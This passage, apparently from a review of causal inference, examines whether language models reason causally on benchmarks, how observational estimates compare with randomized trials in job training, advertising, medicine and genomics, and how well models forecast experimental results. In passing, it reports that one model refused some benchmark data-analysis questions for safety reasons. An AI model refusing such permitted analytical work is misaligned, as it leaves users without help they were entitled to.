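The researchers then removed the background statement, the graph, or both from the questions, and the accuracy of five frontier models fell by only 0.6 to 4.2 percentage points. When they removed one or all of the probabilities, nobody could have calculated the answers, but the models still scored 11 to 21 points above chance. GPT-5.2 answered one question correctly every time, but was almost always wrong when the researchers changed "hard-working" to "working". On a nearly identical question about other variables, it was right only 8% of the time with the original wording.

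### What the shortcuts leave unexplained

The small loss from deleting the graph is weaker evidence against causal reasoning than it seems, because many questions of this kind can be answered without the graph. A statistician who knew only the recovery rates with and without a drug, and had to answer yes or no, would also compare the rates and would usually be right. Dai and colleagues found that 57.9% of the interventional and counterfactual problems they generated had a simpler solution from a lower level of Pearl's hierarchy. For example, if nothing confounds a treatment, P(y | do(x)) is just P(y | x). Even when all the numbers are removed, a model may still answer correctly using facts from its training, such as that smoking causes cancer.

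The results for separate types of question also fit poorly with the idea that the models learned the same patterns as the forest:

| Type of question | Random forest | GPT-5.2, reasoning | GPT-5.5, reasoning | GPT-5.6 Sol, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average treatment effect | 96.8% | 99.6% | 99.6% | 99.1% |
| Collider bias (two causes of a third variable) | 100% | 58.6% | 94.5% | 69.7% |
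| Deterministic counterfactual | 48.6% | 88.9% | 94.0% | 93.4% |

Deterministic counterfactuals are puzzles like Pearl's firing squad, where fixed rules connect the events. The forest scored near chance on these, while the language models got about nine in ten right, so they must have used something that the forest's features don't capture. Collider questions have the easiest pattern in the dataset. If GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.6 Sol had absorbed CLadder's patterns in training, they should have answered nearly all of these questions correctly, but they did much worse on them than on the other types. Exposure to CLadder in training may still have raised some scores, but it is unlikely to explain them fully.

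The word-deletion results probably come from GPT-5.2 without reasoning. The questions tested were about overall probabilities, like the one about uvzi. GPT-5.2 got 99% of questions of this type right with reasoning and 75% without, and a model that gets 99% right should rarely score as low as 8% on a question of ordinary difficulty.

Faults in CLadder make very high scores hard to interpret. Dai and colleagues checked 50 of its questions and found two with too little information, five that were ambiguous and one with a wrong answer in the key. A perfect reasoner who guessed on the seven unclear questions and was marked wrong on the mislabeled one would average 91%. GPT-5.5 scored slightly higher, so it may have learned some of the answer key's conventions, but a sample of 50 is too small to tell.

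### Chance-level scores on CounterBench

Models that have learned to reason about causes should also do well on similar tests from other researchers. Clarke and colleagues tested this with CounterBench, a set of counterfactual questions about invented things. Seven GPT models, two of them tested both with and without reasoning, scored between 48.6% and 52.2%, about the 50% expected from guessing. The random forest scored 79.1%. Clarke and colleagues conclude that high performance on CLadder does not carry over.

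This reversal is strange because CounterBench's questions closely resemble CLadder's deterministic counterfactuals, on which the forest did no better than chance and GPT-5.5 got 94% right. It seems more likely that something is wrong with CounterBench, or with how the researchers used it, than that GPT-5.5 can solve such puzzles in one test and not at all in the other.

The answer key may be part of the problem. In an example from Dai and colleagues about invented events, Blaf has a 20% chance of occurring and causes Ziklo. Either Blaf or Ziklo is enough to cause Trune, which leads to Vork and then to Lumbo. The question is whether Lumbo would occur without Ziklo, given that Trune occurred. The keyed answer is yes. This is right if each effect occurs exactly when at least one of its listed causes does, because Trune then implies Blaf, and Blaf would bring about Trune and Lumbo without Ziklo.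 But if Ziklo can also occur on its own, it alone may have caused Trune, and Lumbo might not occur without it. Someone who took the question to be about a new case, where nobody knows whether Trune occurred, would answer that Lumbo probably wouldn't occur, since Blaf is unlikely.

Ambiguous labels can't be the whole explanation, because the forest could not have reached 79% if the labels were close to random. The instructions given to the models may matter more. Clarke and colleagues told the commercial models to answer in one word. OLMo-3.1-32B, an open model, scored 50.4% in their tests but 68.3% in Dai and colleagues' tests, which also used 1,200 CounterBench questions. Even Qwen3-4B, a very small model, scored 67.6% in Dai and colleagues' tests, about 15 points more than GPT-5.6 Sol with reasoning scored in Clarke and colleagues' tests. The smaller model is very unlikely to be that much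 better.

If half the correct answers were yes, a model that answered "no" to nearly everything would score about 50%. Counting each model's yes and no answers would show whether this happened. Until someone does that count and repeats the test with less restrictive instructions, the CounterBench scores are poor evidence about what the newest models can do. The scores do show that surface features predict CounterBench's answers fairly well, which is a flaw in that test too.

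### Renaming the variables

Yu and Zhou tested more directly whether models rely on the meanings of words. They took 1,500 CLadder questions about everyday things and replaced the variables' names with placeholders, so that "smoking" became X₁ and "cancer" became X₂. The graph, the numbers and the correct answer stayed the same. Five open models with 3.8 to 14 billion parameters had these average scores:

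| Level of question | Original names | Placeholders |
|---|---|---|
| Association | 50.8% | 51.2% |
| Intervention | 61.8% | 54.2% |
| Counterfactual | 56.0% | 53.4% |

When the names in interventional questions were replaced, the models lost 7.6 of the roughly 12 points by which they had beaten chance. The loss was larger on topics where people have strong causal beliefs, at 21 points for vaccines and 12 for smoking. When the original names were already nonsense words, replacing them made almost no difference. So the models had been relying on what they had learned about smoking and cancer, not only on the numbers in the question.

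The unchanged score on association questions, which Yu and Zhou cite, is weak evidence that placeholders don't simply make every question harder. The models were already guessing on those questions, so making them harder would not have lowered the score. The result with nonsense words is better evidence.

Nine larger open models, including Llama 4 Maverick and DeepSeek-V3.2, lost an average of 6.7 points on interventional questions, but Yu and Zhou made them answer without writing out any steps. Many people would also rely on what they know about smoking if they had to answer a probability problem at a glance. When Clarke and colleagues let GPT-5.5 reason, it correctly answered 94.1% of CLadder questions with nonsense words, 95.2% of those whose causal relations contradict common sense, and 94.2% of the easy set. Reasoning therefore seems to remove most of the dependence on familiar words,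 at least when the questions state the graph and the numbers.

Yu and Zhou found larger losses on two multiple-choice tests, CRASS and e-CARE, where they replaced every noun. These losses are less informative because the tests are about everyday events, and even someone who reasons well can't say what would happen next without knowing what the nouns refer to.

Wording can also matter in more realistic analysis. According to Clarke and colleagues, Du and others (2025) found that changing variable labels changed models' conclusions on CausalPitfalls, a benchmark on statistical traps such as survivorship bias.

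### What fine-tuning teaches

If fine-tuning on causal problems teaches only the patterns of one test, it should improve scores on that test but not on others, as Clarke and colleagues' explanation predicts. One of the training sets that Dai and colleagues compared, made of problems adapted from CLadder, had this effect. It raised Qwen3-4B's score on CLadder from 71% to 82% but lowered its average over seven causal tests from 58% to 54%. Its score on counterfactual questions about computer code fell from 59% to 32%.

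Training on Dai and colleagues' own dataset gave better results. It contains 66,603 problems of 18 types, each written in symbols, as a computer program or as a story, and the researchers removed many of the problems that had simpler solutions. After training on it, Qwen3-4B averaged 68% on the seven tests. Its F1 score on Corr2Cause rose from 32% to 48%, although the training set contained no Corr2Cause problems, and its score on the code questions rose from 59% to 77%. A pattern specific to one generator could hardly help on such different tests. However, the trained model still solved only about half of the new problems from Dai and colleagues' own generator. *Can Post-Training Transform LLMs into Causal Reasoners?* (2026) also reports that training on causal problems improved scores on other benchmarks, though Clarke and colleagues point out that it did not check for shortcuts.

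### Analyzing data and declining to answer

Analysts usually work from a description of the situation and a table of imperfect measurements rather than a list of probabilities, and they must decide whether the data can answer the question at all. *CausalDS* (Leban, Saarinen and Sun, 2026) tested twelve language models on tasks of this kind. Each task includes a newly generated story and a table of data, both based on a hidden structural causal model. The language models can write and run code, and the correct response is to abstain if the effect isn't identifiable. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) points out that most benchmarks don't include this option.

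These are the average pass rates of some of the models over three runs, on questions that are either right or wrong, including whether to abstain:

| Model | Realistic exam | Hard exam |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 96.1% | 90.4% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68.6% | 85.4% |
| DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | 73.5% | 83.9% |
| GLM 5.3 | 72.8% | 73.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 81.0% | 69.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 59.2% | 47.4% |

Claude Fable 5.1 scored lower on the realistic exam partly because it refused some questions for safety reasons. Leban and colleagues removed from the hard exam the stories that triggered such refusals. The realistic exam also has only about 34 questions of this type, so small differences between models mean little.

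All twelve language models that Leban and colleagues tested recovered the causal graph from the story almost perfectly. This is good evidence that they can read causal structure from text, because the stories were new. The results also stayed stable when the researchers changed the story and the variable names but kept the same underlying causal model.

The models differed much more in deciding what follows from a graph. Their most common error was to claim that an effect was identifiable when it wasn't, usually because the story contained an instrument. In the drug example, the reminder to doctors was an instrument, but it gave the average effect only under a further assumption about which patients' treatment it changed. A model that concludes an effect is identifiable because there is an instrument is applying a familiar textbook association, so it can read the structure correctly and still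 follow a surface pattern when it draws the conclusion.

Several models that answered nearly every answerable question correctly abstained on only about half of the unanswerable ones. The models also overstated their certainty in numerical estimates, with 95% intervals that contained the true value less than 95% of the time. In three quarters of the misses, the interval was in the right place but too narrow. GPT-6 Astra led the realistic exam but placed fourth on the hard one once the researchers also counted numerical answers, mostly because its intervals were poor.

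Other tests cover more of an analyst's work. Leban and colleagues describe two of them. CausalReasoningBenchmark uses real datasets and scores both the choice of method and the resulting estimate against a reference analysis. In CausalGame, agents investigate 14 fictional worlds with noisy measurements, and their reports earn credit for causal claims that the evidence supports. *The Illusion of What If* (2026) tests open-ended answers to "what if" questions. GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7 did best of the six models tested, but all six were far from perfect, and they did better on science and technology than on other subjects.

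### A result that would settle the question

A yes-or-no answer doesn't reveal how a language model reached it. One solution is to have the language model write down its causal model, then run that causal model under new interventions. *ReplaySCM* (Batzoglou, 2026) does this with small systems of on-off variables. It gives each language model the results of several interventions and asks for a logical rule for every variable that depends on others. A program then checks whether the rules reproduce those results and correctly predict the results of other interventions.

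GPT-5.4, the best of the language models, fully solved 34% of the problems when given the causal order of the variables and 29% when it wasn't. Two search programs solved 54% to 62%. The programs almost always found rules that fit the evidence, but different rules can fit the same experiments, so some of the programs' rules failed on new experiments. When GPT-5.4 was given the order and found rules that fit all the evidence, those rules correctly predicted every new intervention 56% of the time, nearly as often as the programs' rules did. Its main difficulty was finding rules that fit, which it had to do without running code. Guessing would almost never solve these problems, so GPT-5.4 can sometimes build a correct causal model from experiments, but not reliably.

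Researchers could test whether models use a graph they are given by writing pairs of questions with identical numbers but different graphs. Both questions could use the hospital's table. In one version, the two groups of patients are severe and mild cases, and severity influences who gets the drug. The right calculation adjusts for severity, and the drug raises recovery by 12.5 points. In the other version, a coin flip decides who gets the drug, and the two groups are patients who later develop a complication and patients who don't. The drug causes the complication in many patients, so adjusting for it would be a mistake. The right calculation compares the recovery rates of all treated and all untreated patients, which are 65% and 72%, so the drug lowers recovery by 7 points.

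A rule based only on the numbers would give the same answer to both questions in a pair, so it would get exactly one right. A model should earn credit only for getting both right. The researchers would also need control pairs, in which a sentence changes but the graph and the answer don't. To avoid the problems with CLadder and CounterBench, they should keep the questions private, check them for ambiguity, let the models reason before answering, and train a random forest on similar questions for comparison.

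If a model got nearly all the pairs right, including those with unfamiliar graphs and invented names, surface patterns could no longer plausibly explain its answers. Surface patterns would be the best explanation if irrelevant changes altered its answers about as often as changes to the graph did. GPT-6 Astra's results on CausalDS suggest that the newest models would do well on these pairs, at least when the text states clearly what affects what.

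## Do effects inferred from observational data match experiments?

Researchers can grade answers on a benchmark such as CausalDS because they wrote the system that produced the data. They don't know the true effects on real outcomes, such as whether a patient recovers or a worker finds a job, so the best available reference is a randomized trial. They estimate an effect from observational data and compare it with the result of a trial on the same question.

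In the most common version, researchers keep the people the trial treated but discard its control group. They then use observational data to predict how the treated people would have fared without treatment. Both estimates start from the same treated people, so any gap between them comes from the comparison:

observational estimate − trial estimate = control group's average outcome − predicted outcome without treatment

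If a trial's control group earned $9,000 a year and the observational method predicted $10,000, the method's estimate of the effect would be $1,000 lower than the trial's. Part of that gap may be due to chance, since control groups are often small.

### Job training in the 1970s

The economist Robert LaLonde published the best-known comparison of experimental and observational estimates in 1986. Imbens and Xu (2024) retell and reanalyze it in *Comparing Experimental and Nonexperimental Methods*. The National Supported Work program gave up to 12 months of training to people with very poor job prospects, such as former prisoners and high school dropouts. In the trial data, it raised men's yearly earnings by about $886 and women's by about $851. LaLonde replaced the control group with people from two national surveys and applied the standard statistical methods of the time. His estimates varied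 widely, and many were large and negative. How well a model fit the data was little help in judging whether its estimate was right.

The survey respondents were very different from the trainees. In 1975, before the training, men in the trial earned about $3,000, while men in the two surveys earned about $14,000 and $19,000.

In 1999, Rajeev Dehejia and Sadek Wahba reached a more hopeful conclusion. They studied the men whose 1974 earnings were also on record and compared them only with survey respondents who had similar propensity scores. A propensity score is a person's estimated probability of treatment, given their recorded traits. The resulting estimates came close to the trial's result of $1,794 for these men.

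Imbens and Xu applied a range of modern methods to the same data, after removing people who had no good match in the other group. With one survey, the estimates centered on the trial's result for the remaining men, $1,911. With the other, every estimate was negative while the trial's result was $306, though the samples were too small to rule out chance. The methods roughly agreed in both cases, so agreement among methods is weak evidence that they are right.

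The researchers also ran a placebo test, which looks for an effect where none can exist, by estimating the "effect" of the training on earnings in 1975, before the training began. The trial data correctly gave an effect near zero, but with survey respondents as the comparison group, every method gave a large negative effect. This was true even for the survey that had reproduced the trial's result, which suggests that the earlier match was partly luck. The test isn't conclusive, because it has to leave out 1975 earnings, which the main analysis adjusts for.

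A method can estimate the average effect correctly and still make large errors for particular groups. Before Imbens and Xu removed the poor matches, one method gave nearly the right average effect with the first survey, but its estimates for men with particular traits ranged from −$5,667 to $7,102. In the trial data, the estimates ranged from −$236 to $3,817.

### Thousands of variables at Facebook

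LaLonde knew only a few facts about each person. *Close Enough?* (Gordon, Moakler and Zettelmeyer, 2022) drew on more than 5,000 variables on each Facebook user, along with 663 randomized experiments on advertising campaigns. In each experiment, Facebook withheld the campaign's ads from a randomly chosen control group. To imitate an advertiser who had run no experiment, the researchers ignored that group and compared users who saw the ads with users who could have seen them but didn't.

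Their better method was double machine learning, which is related to the adjustment formula but more flexible. One model uses people's traits to predict their outcomes without treatment, and another uses them to predict their chance of treatment. The method first takes the average difference between treated people's actual outcomes and the first model's predictions. It then subtracts that model's average error on untreated people, giving more weight to those who resemble the treated. For example, if untreated people who resemble a program's participants earn $500 more than the model predicts, the method subtracts $500 from the estimated effect. It cannot correct for a confounder that neither model includes.

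The researchers measured each campaign's lift, the percentage by which the ads raised an outcome. These are the medians:

| Outcome | Experiments | Double machine learning | Matching on propensity scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early step, such as viewing a page | 29% | 83% | 173% |
| Middle step, such as filling a cart | 18% | 58% | 176% |
| Final step, such as a purchase | 5% | 24% | 64% |

For final steps, the median estimate from double machine learning was nearly five times the median experimental result. The estimate was higher because Facebook auctions each opportunity to show an ad rather than showing ads at random, and the auction takes into account how likely the user is to respond. People who see an ad for shoes were therefore probably more likely to buy shoes anyway.

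To undo this selection, an analyst would need the information each auction used at the time, but advertising platforms typically don't keep it. Gordon and colleagues therefore call the failure more of a "data problem" than a "model problem". Both methods did better on campaigns aimed at new customers than on those aimed at people who had probably already dealt with the advertiser.

### Job training again, with tax records

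Chetty, Fogel and colleagues (2026) returned to LaLonde's subject in *Experimentally Validated Digital Twins*, with much better data. They compared observational estimates with the results of 37 trials of job training and employment programs, conducted between 2000 and 2019. They drew comparison groups from tax records covering 327 million American adults. For each trial, they trained models on nonparticipants of similar ages in the same counties, and used double machine learning to estimate what the participants would have earned without the program. The models used five years of earnings, employers' industries, family circumstances and neighborhoods.

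The researchers describe three programs in detail. These are the estimated effects on yearly earnings two to five years after enrollment:

| Program | Trial | Tax records |
|---|---|---|
| Year Up United (training and an internship for young adults) | $9,627 | $10,116 |
| Per Scholas (a 15-week computing course) | $8,747 | $8,497 |
| Los Angeles Paid Work Experience (subsidized jobs) | $2,004 | $1,913 |

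Across all 37 trials, the correlation between the tax-record estimates and the trial estimates was 0.93. The tax-record estimates were still biased, and a statistical test firmly rejected the hypothesis that chance explained all the gaps. Their root-mean-square bias was $1,717. With chance error added, their typical total error was $2,073, slightly below the trials' own $2,126. That comparison assumes the larger numbers of participants that programs have outside trials. With only as many participants as the trials had, the tax-record estimates' typical error would be $2,257.

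The two kinds of estimate have errors of about the same size. Enrolling more people would shrink the trials' error, but adding more tax records would not remove the bias in the observational estimates.

Whether an error of $2,000 is small depends on the decision. The programs' true effects have a standard deviation of $5,699, so the method can distinguish a very good program from a poor one. But it can't show that the Los Angeles program worked at all, because its estimate of $1,913 has a margin of error of about $3,600 once possible bias is included. The trial gave almost the same estimate with a margin of about $1,600, which is small enough to rule out zero.

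Chetty has a financial interest in the method as head of Opportunity Capital, which builds on it to invest in training programs.

### What the data had to contain

Gordon et al. (on Facebook ads) and Chetty et al. (on job training) both used double machine learning on enormous datasets, and the Facebook data had far more variables per person. Their results probably differed because past earnings reflect much of why people enroll in job training and what they would earn without it, whereas Facebook's variables missed much of what decided who saw an ad. Ads also have small effects on purchases, so even modest selection bias can exceed them.

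Chetty and colleagues tested the importance of particular variables by leaving some out:

| Variables in the models | Typical bias |
|---|---|
| Neighborhood and location only | $13,021 |
| Demographics only | $10,603 |
| Work history only | $3,822 |
| All three | $1,717 |

They also needed flexible models. When they imitated LaLonde's approach, using his variables, linear regression and a sample the size of his survey's, the typical bias was $4,485. On the much larger sample, the bias was $3,279 with machine learning and LaLonde's variables, and $2,698 with linear regression and the full set of variables. It fell to $1,717 only when they combined the larger sample, the full set of variables and machine learning.

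A missing variable does little harm if it doesn't affect the outcome being measured. Many adults enter training because they have just lost a job, which their earlier tax records can't show, so the models predicted earnings that were too high for the year of enrollment. But these setbacks were mostly temporary, and in later years the predictions matched the control groups again. Estimates of the training's effect would therefore have been much less accurate for the first year than for later ones.

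In education, *Lurking Inferential Monsters?* (2019) reports that the few comparisons of school programs typically found close agreement between observational and experimental estimates. Chetty and colleagues, however, describe a study by Bernard and others that used trials in developing countries and found substantial bias in observational estimates, even with double machine learning. This may be partly because the study's datasets were as small as those experimenters usually have.

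### Drug trials and insurance records

An observational study's result can also differ from a trial's because the two estimate different effects. In the drug example, a trial that enrolled all patients would find an effect of 12.5 points. A study of the hospital's records might estimate the effect on the patients who took the drug. Since 80% of them had the severe form, the correct answer would be 0.8 × 20 + 0.2 × 5 = 17 points. The two results would differ by 4.5 points even though neither was biased. *Bias and high-dimensional adjustment in observational studies of peer effects* (2017) points out that researchers have commonly attributed such gaps to bias, although there are often other explanations.

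One remedy is a doubly randomized preference trial. Researchers first randomly assign people either to enter a randomized trial or to choose their own treatment, so the two groups are similar at the start.

Researchers can try to imitate an existing trial using patient records, an approach called target trial emulation. They write down who could enter the trial, what treatments it compared, when follow-up began and what counted as the outcome. They then look for patients in the records who fit that description, and adjust for differences between the treatment groups.

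The RCT-DUPLICATE project, whose main results appeared in the medical journal *JAMA* in 2023, emulated 32 drug trials in this way using three American insurance databases. According to *Assessing the replicability of RCTs in RWE emulations*, the project included both published trials and trials that were still running. The running trials are a stronger test, because nobody could adjust the emulation to fit a result that didn't exist yet.

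The emulations agreed better with the trials when the two designs matched closely. A later analysis of the project states its conclusion in its title, *Design Differences Explain Variation in Results Between Randomized Trials and Their Non-Randomized Emulations*. This is plausible, but the analysis was exploratory, and it's easy to attribute a disagreement to design differences after seeing the results. Confounding may also be worse when a trial is hard to imitate. For example, insurance records contain no patients on a placebo, so an emulation has to use some other comparison group, whose members may differ from the treated patients in ways the records don't show.

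Older evidence also shows why agreement on average isn't enough. *Comparative effectiveness and safety of pharmaceuticals assessed in observational studies* combines 29 reviews that compared observational drug studies with trials. The median ratio of the observational result to the trial result was 0.92, where 1 is perfect agreement. But 43.2% of the comparisons showed what the authors call "extreme" differences, so the median gives a doctor little assurance about any one drug.

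### Switching off genes

Biology allows a different kind of test because laboratories can run thousands of interventions on cells. Geneformer and scGPT are foundation models trained on measurements of gene activity in large numbers of individual cells. According to *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, this initial training used unperturbed cells, meaning cells that no experimenter had altered. To predict the effect of switching off a gene, a user can set its activity to zero in the model's input and see what the model predicts for the other genes.

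Confounding can cause such a model to make errors. For example, if gene A activates both B and C, the model may wrongly predict that switching off B lowers C.

In *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025) compared how well five foundation models, two other deep networks and deliberately simple methods predict how altering one or two genes changes gene activity. None of the seven deep-learning models beat the simple methods. Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025), in *Simple controls exceed best deep learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness*, also report a simple method that outperformed the best deep-learning methods.

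One simple method that *Systema* tested on ten datasets predicts the same result for every new gene, the average over all the altered cells in the training data. It did about as well as established methods, including scGPT. This can happen if most alterations disturb a cell in similar ways. But a method that gives every gene the same answer can't help a biologist choose which gene to target, and a complex model that only does as well may not be much more useful. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS* had earlier reported that its network outperformed the alternatives, but for single genes it compared the network only with another network, a model of how genes regulate one another, and the assumption that nothing changes.

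GEARS and some versions of the foundation models also trained on cells that experimenters had altered, so these results are not a pure test of learning from observation. If anything, this training makes the poor results more surprising.

The debate continued in 2026. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* reports that many benchmarks found no advantage for foundation models, but that several newer ones found the models do better on some measures. The review's assessment is that "the jury is still out". *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reports that a method without neural networks did at least as well as deep models on four datasets in a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a stimulus.

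### Questions that no trial has answered

People most need observational estimates when there is no trial to check them against. Chetty and colleagues therefore assume that the bias for a new program, city or year comes from the same distribution as the biases in their 37 comparisons, and they include the typical bias of $1,717 in the margin of error. On this assumption, they estimate that Year Up United's effect on earnings after two years rose from $5,198 for people who enrolled in 2007 to $12,000 for those who enrolled in 2017.

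Relying on an old trial also takes an assumption, namely that the effect is the same in the new place or year. The 2013–2014 trial of Year Up United had a standard error of $891. If the effect somewhere else differs from the trial's by Δ, the tax-record estimate has the smaller expected squared error when

Δ² > 2,073² − 891²

or when Δ is more than about $1,872. Across the trial's own nine sites, the standard deviation of the effects was about $7,000. A slightly biased estimate for the right city can therefore easily be better than an unbiased one for other cities.

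The weak point is the assumption about bias. When Chetty and colleagues left out the welfare-to-work and subsidized-job programs, the estimated bias for the rest fell to zero. They take this to mean that $1,717 is a cautious figure for ordinary training programs. But the bias for the omitted programs must then be larger than $1,717, so the figure would be too low for a new program of that kind. They limit the method to career training for adults with work histories, at programs that accept everyone or screen only for basic skills.

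Using the estimates to decide funding could also change their bias, because programs would have a reason to admit people who would earn more anyway. Suppose motivated people earn $4,000 a year more than others with the same tax records. If half of a program's participants were motivated and it began to admit only motivated people, its estimated effect would rise by $2,000, even if its teaching stayed the same.

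The medical questions that researchers have checked against experiments are not typical of those they haven't. RCT-DUPLICATE was limited to trials whose treatments, patients and outcomes could be found in insurance records. *Concordance between target trial emulation and randomised controlled trials*, a systematic review, found 106 pairs of emulations and trials, 93% of which were about drugs. (A July 2026 correction removed one pair whose emulation had partly relied on trial data, and slightly changed the results.) These comparisons are little help in judging whether records can reveal the effects of surgery.

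*Uncovering Bias Mechanisms in Observational Studies* (2025) cites work by Fawkes and others on fundamental limits to how far trials can confirm or refute observational findings. It also describes methods that compare trials and observational studies within groups of patients, which can expose errors that cancel out in the overall average.

Without a trial, an analyst can still run placebo tests. Imbens and Xu describe a study of Massachusetts lottery winners that easily passed one. The researchers had six years of earnings data from before each win and knew a good deal about what determined the size of the prize. Passing makes an estimate more credible, but the test would miss a confounder that affects only later outcomes.

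A hospital could check its records in a similar way to Chetty and colleagues. Before estimating the effect of a new drug that has no trial, its analysts could apply the same method to several drugs that have trials and compare their estimates with the trial results. The errors would be a reasonable guide to the likely error for the new drug if doctors prescribed it for similar reasons, but a poor one if they kept it for patients for whom every other treatment had failed.

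## Can language models forecast the results of experiments?

If a new drug has not been tested in a trial and the records are of little use, a hospital could use a language model to predict what a trial would find. Researchers have tried two ways of doing this. One is to have the model answer as each of many imagined participants, some treated and some not, and compare the two groups' answers. The other is to give the model the plan for a trial and ask directly for the effect. Researchers can check either forecast once the real result is known.

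### Simulated participants

*Can large language models help predict results* (Lippert, Dreber and colleagues, 2024) describes an early test in which models forecast the results of one large study of emotions, gender and social perceptions. GPT-4's forecasts had a correlation of 0.89 with the measured effects, about the same as the 0.87 for the combined forecasts of 119 experts. The correlation for the older GPT-3.5 was only 0.07.

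Ashokkumar, Hewitt and colleagues (2026) ran a much broader test in *Large Language Models Can Predict the Results of Social Science Experiments*, published in *Nature*. They collected 70 survey experiments on representative samples of Americans, with 119,330 participants and 469 measured effects. GPT-4 simulated how such a sample would respond to each version of the survey, and the difference between the simulated responses was its forecast of the effect. The forecasts correlated strongly with the real effects and were about as accurate as pooled human forecasts. Hullman, Broska and colleagues (2026), in *This human study did not involve human subjects*, report a correlation of about 0.85 for a 2024 version of the work. The correlation remained high for experiments that nobody had published or posted online before GPT-4's training data ended, so GPT-4 can't simply have been repeating results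 it had read.

However, the forecast effects were too large. The economist Steve Bickley describes them as around twice the real ones. A correlation doesn't reveal this error, because doubling every forecast leaves the correlation unchanged. Suppose two messages raise vaccination by 4 and 2 percentage points, and the model forecasts 8 and 4. It ranks them correctly, but if a message must raise vaccination by at least 5 points to be worth its cost, a health agency relying on the forecast would pay for the first message when it shouldn't.

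Ashokkumar and colleagues also tested GPT-4 on 15 megastudies, large experiments that each compare many interventions, with 606 effects in all. The correlations were lower but still comparable to those of pooled expert forecasts. They may have been lower because interventions with the same goal often have similar effects, which makes them harder to rank. According to Bickley, combining the model's forecasts with human ones was more accurate in the main study than using either alone.

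Simulations are less reliable when an experiment finds no effect. Hullman and colleagues describe a study by Cui and others (2025) of 156 experiments in psychology and management. Language models reproduced the direction and statistical significance of up to 81% of the main effects, but they produced significant results for up to 83% of the effects that were not significant among people. If both figures applied to the same model, a significant simulated effect would be almost no evidence that people would show one.

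### Who the simulated people are

In a simulated trial, as in a randomized one, the researcher controls who gets the treatment. But the model has to fill in whatever the prompt leaves out about a person, and it may do so differently for treated and untreated people. *The Illusion of Intervention* (2026) found signs of this in simulated surveys and in longer simulated conversations.

In the drug example, suppose the prompts mention only whether a patient takes the drug. The model has learned from its training text that doctors usually give the drug to the sickest patients, so it might simulate 80% of treated patients as severe cases, and 20% of untreated ones. Even if it used the correct recovery rate for every kind of patient, the simulated trial would have the same confounding as the hospital's records, and the drug would again appear to lower recovery by 7 percentage points.

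Stating each patient's severity in the prompt would fix this problem, and the paper reports that specifying relevant traits made the simulated effects more stable. It also recommends a form of placebo test, which in this example could compare how severe the disease was on arrival in each group. If the severity differs, the model is simulating different kinds of patients in each group.

Even without this problem, a simulated trial measures the treatment's effect on the model's answers. *Statistical Foundations of LLM-based A/B Testing* (2026) examines when this equals the effect on people. It also notes that if the prompt doesn't say what the treatment is, the simulation may miss how it affects people, but revealing the experiment's design may itself change the model's answers.

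### Forecasts from trial plans

Economists often register the plan of a trial before running it. In *Can Artificial Intelligence Forecast Treatment Effects in Economics?*, Vivalt (2026) gave these plans to language models and asked them to forecast the size of each effect, without simulating participants. Vivalt then compared the forecasts with results released after the models' training data ended. The studies covered subjects such as AI tutoring, job search and HIV medication, and nearly all were randomized.

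To make the effects comparable, Vivalt divided each by the standard deviation (SD) of its outcome. In the drug example, where 60% of patients recover without the drug, one SD is 49 percentage points, so the drug's effect of 12.5 points is about 0.26 SD. These are the errors for GPT-6 Astra on 862 questions from 21 papers released since May 2026:

| Forecast | Median error | Average error | Mean squared error |
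|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 0.053 SD | 0.098 SD | 0.021 |
| Average effect in the other papers | 0.082 SD | 0.122 SD | 0.035 |
| Always zero | – | – | 0.040 |

A median error of 0.053 SD would be 2.6 percentage points in the drug example, but most of the effects were small too. The mean squared error of always guessing zero is the average squared effect, so a typical effect was about √0.040, or 0.20 SD. By the same measure, GPT-6 Astra's typical error was 0.15 SD. Its forecasts removed a little under half of the squared error from guessing zero.

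Some of the remaining error belongs to the trials, because a trial's result also depends on who happened to be in each group. If f is the forecast, τ the true effect and τ̂ the trial's estimate with standard error SE, then on average

(f − τ̂)² = (f − τ)² + SE²

Vivalt therefore subtracted the squared standard error from each forecast's squared error wherever the standard error was known. GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error on those questions was then 0.0145, compared with 0.0323 for using the average result of the other papers as the forecast and 0.0383 for always forecasting zero.

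*How Well Do LLMs Predict Human Behavior?* (Gao, Han and Liang, 2026) measures a language model's knowledge by how many real observations a conventional algorithm would need to predict as well. For an American household survey, it would need about 20 observations for hourly wages and 600 for homeownership. Forecasts of effects can be converted to sample sizes in a similar way. A trial with n participants, half of them treated, has a squared standard error of about 4/n in SD units. This equals the average squared error of GPT-6 Astra's forecasts, 0.0145, when n is 276. So on average, a forecast from GPT-6 Astra was about as accurate as a trial with 280 people, while a guess of zero was as accurate as a trial with about 100.

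### Leaks, outliers and calibration

These forecasts would not be good evidence if the models had already seen the results. Vivalt gave the models no web access and searched for earlier disclosures in places such as seminar abstracts, slides and news coverage. Vivalt excluded a whole paper if any of its results had appeared too early. The models also had to report any results they recalled, and they reported some for the excluded papers but none for the rest. Even after Vivalt dropped the papers with the most accurate forecasts, up to about half of the sample, the models still did better than the average of the other papers.

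Results that leaked in early 2026 can't explain much of GPT-6 Astra's accuracy on the papers released since May 2026. Claude Opus 4.6 couldn't have benefited from those leaks, because its training data ended in August 2025, yet its mean squared error on the same papers was nearly as low (0.0226, compared with 0.0213 for Astra).

Some of the plans did contain legitimate clues. Three of the 21 papers had plans that reported findings from a pilot study, and those three supplied 611 of the 862 questions. With those papers excluded, GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error was 0.023, compared with 0.038 for predicting the average of the other papers, so pilot findings don't explain its advantage.

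The questions cover only 21 papers, and forecasts about the same trial tend to be right or wrong together, so the sample is effectively smaller than the number of questions suggests. Vivalt gave each paper equal weight, and a few badly forecast papers accounted for much of the error. Leaving out any one paper kept GPT-6 Astra's mean squared error between 0.018 and 0.022, but there are too few papers for finer comparisons. Vivalt also compared the models with predictions from older collections of similar trials, adjusted for the larger effects in those collections. GPT-6 Astra did better, but the difference could have been due to chance (p = 0.12). None of these benchmarks used human experts' forecasts of the same trials.

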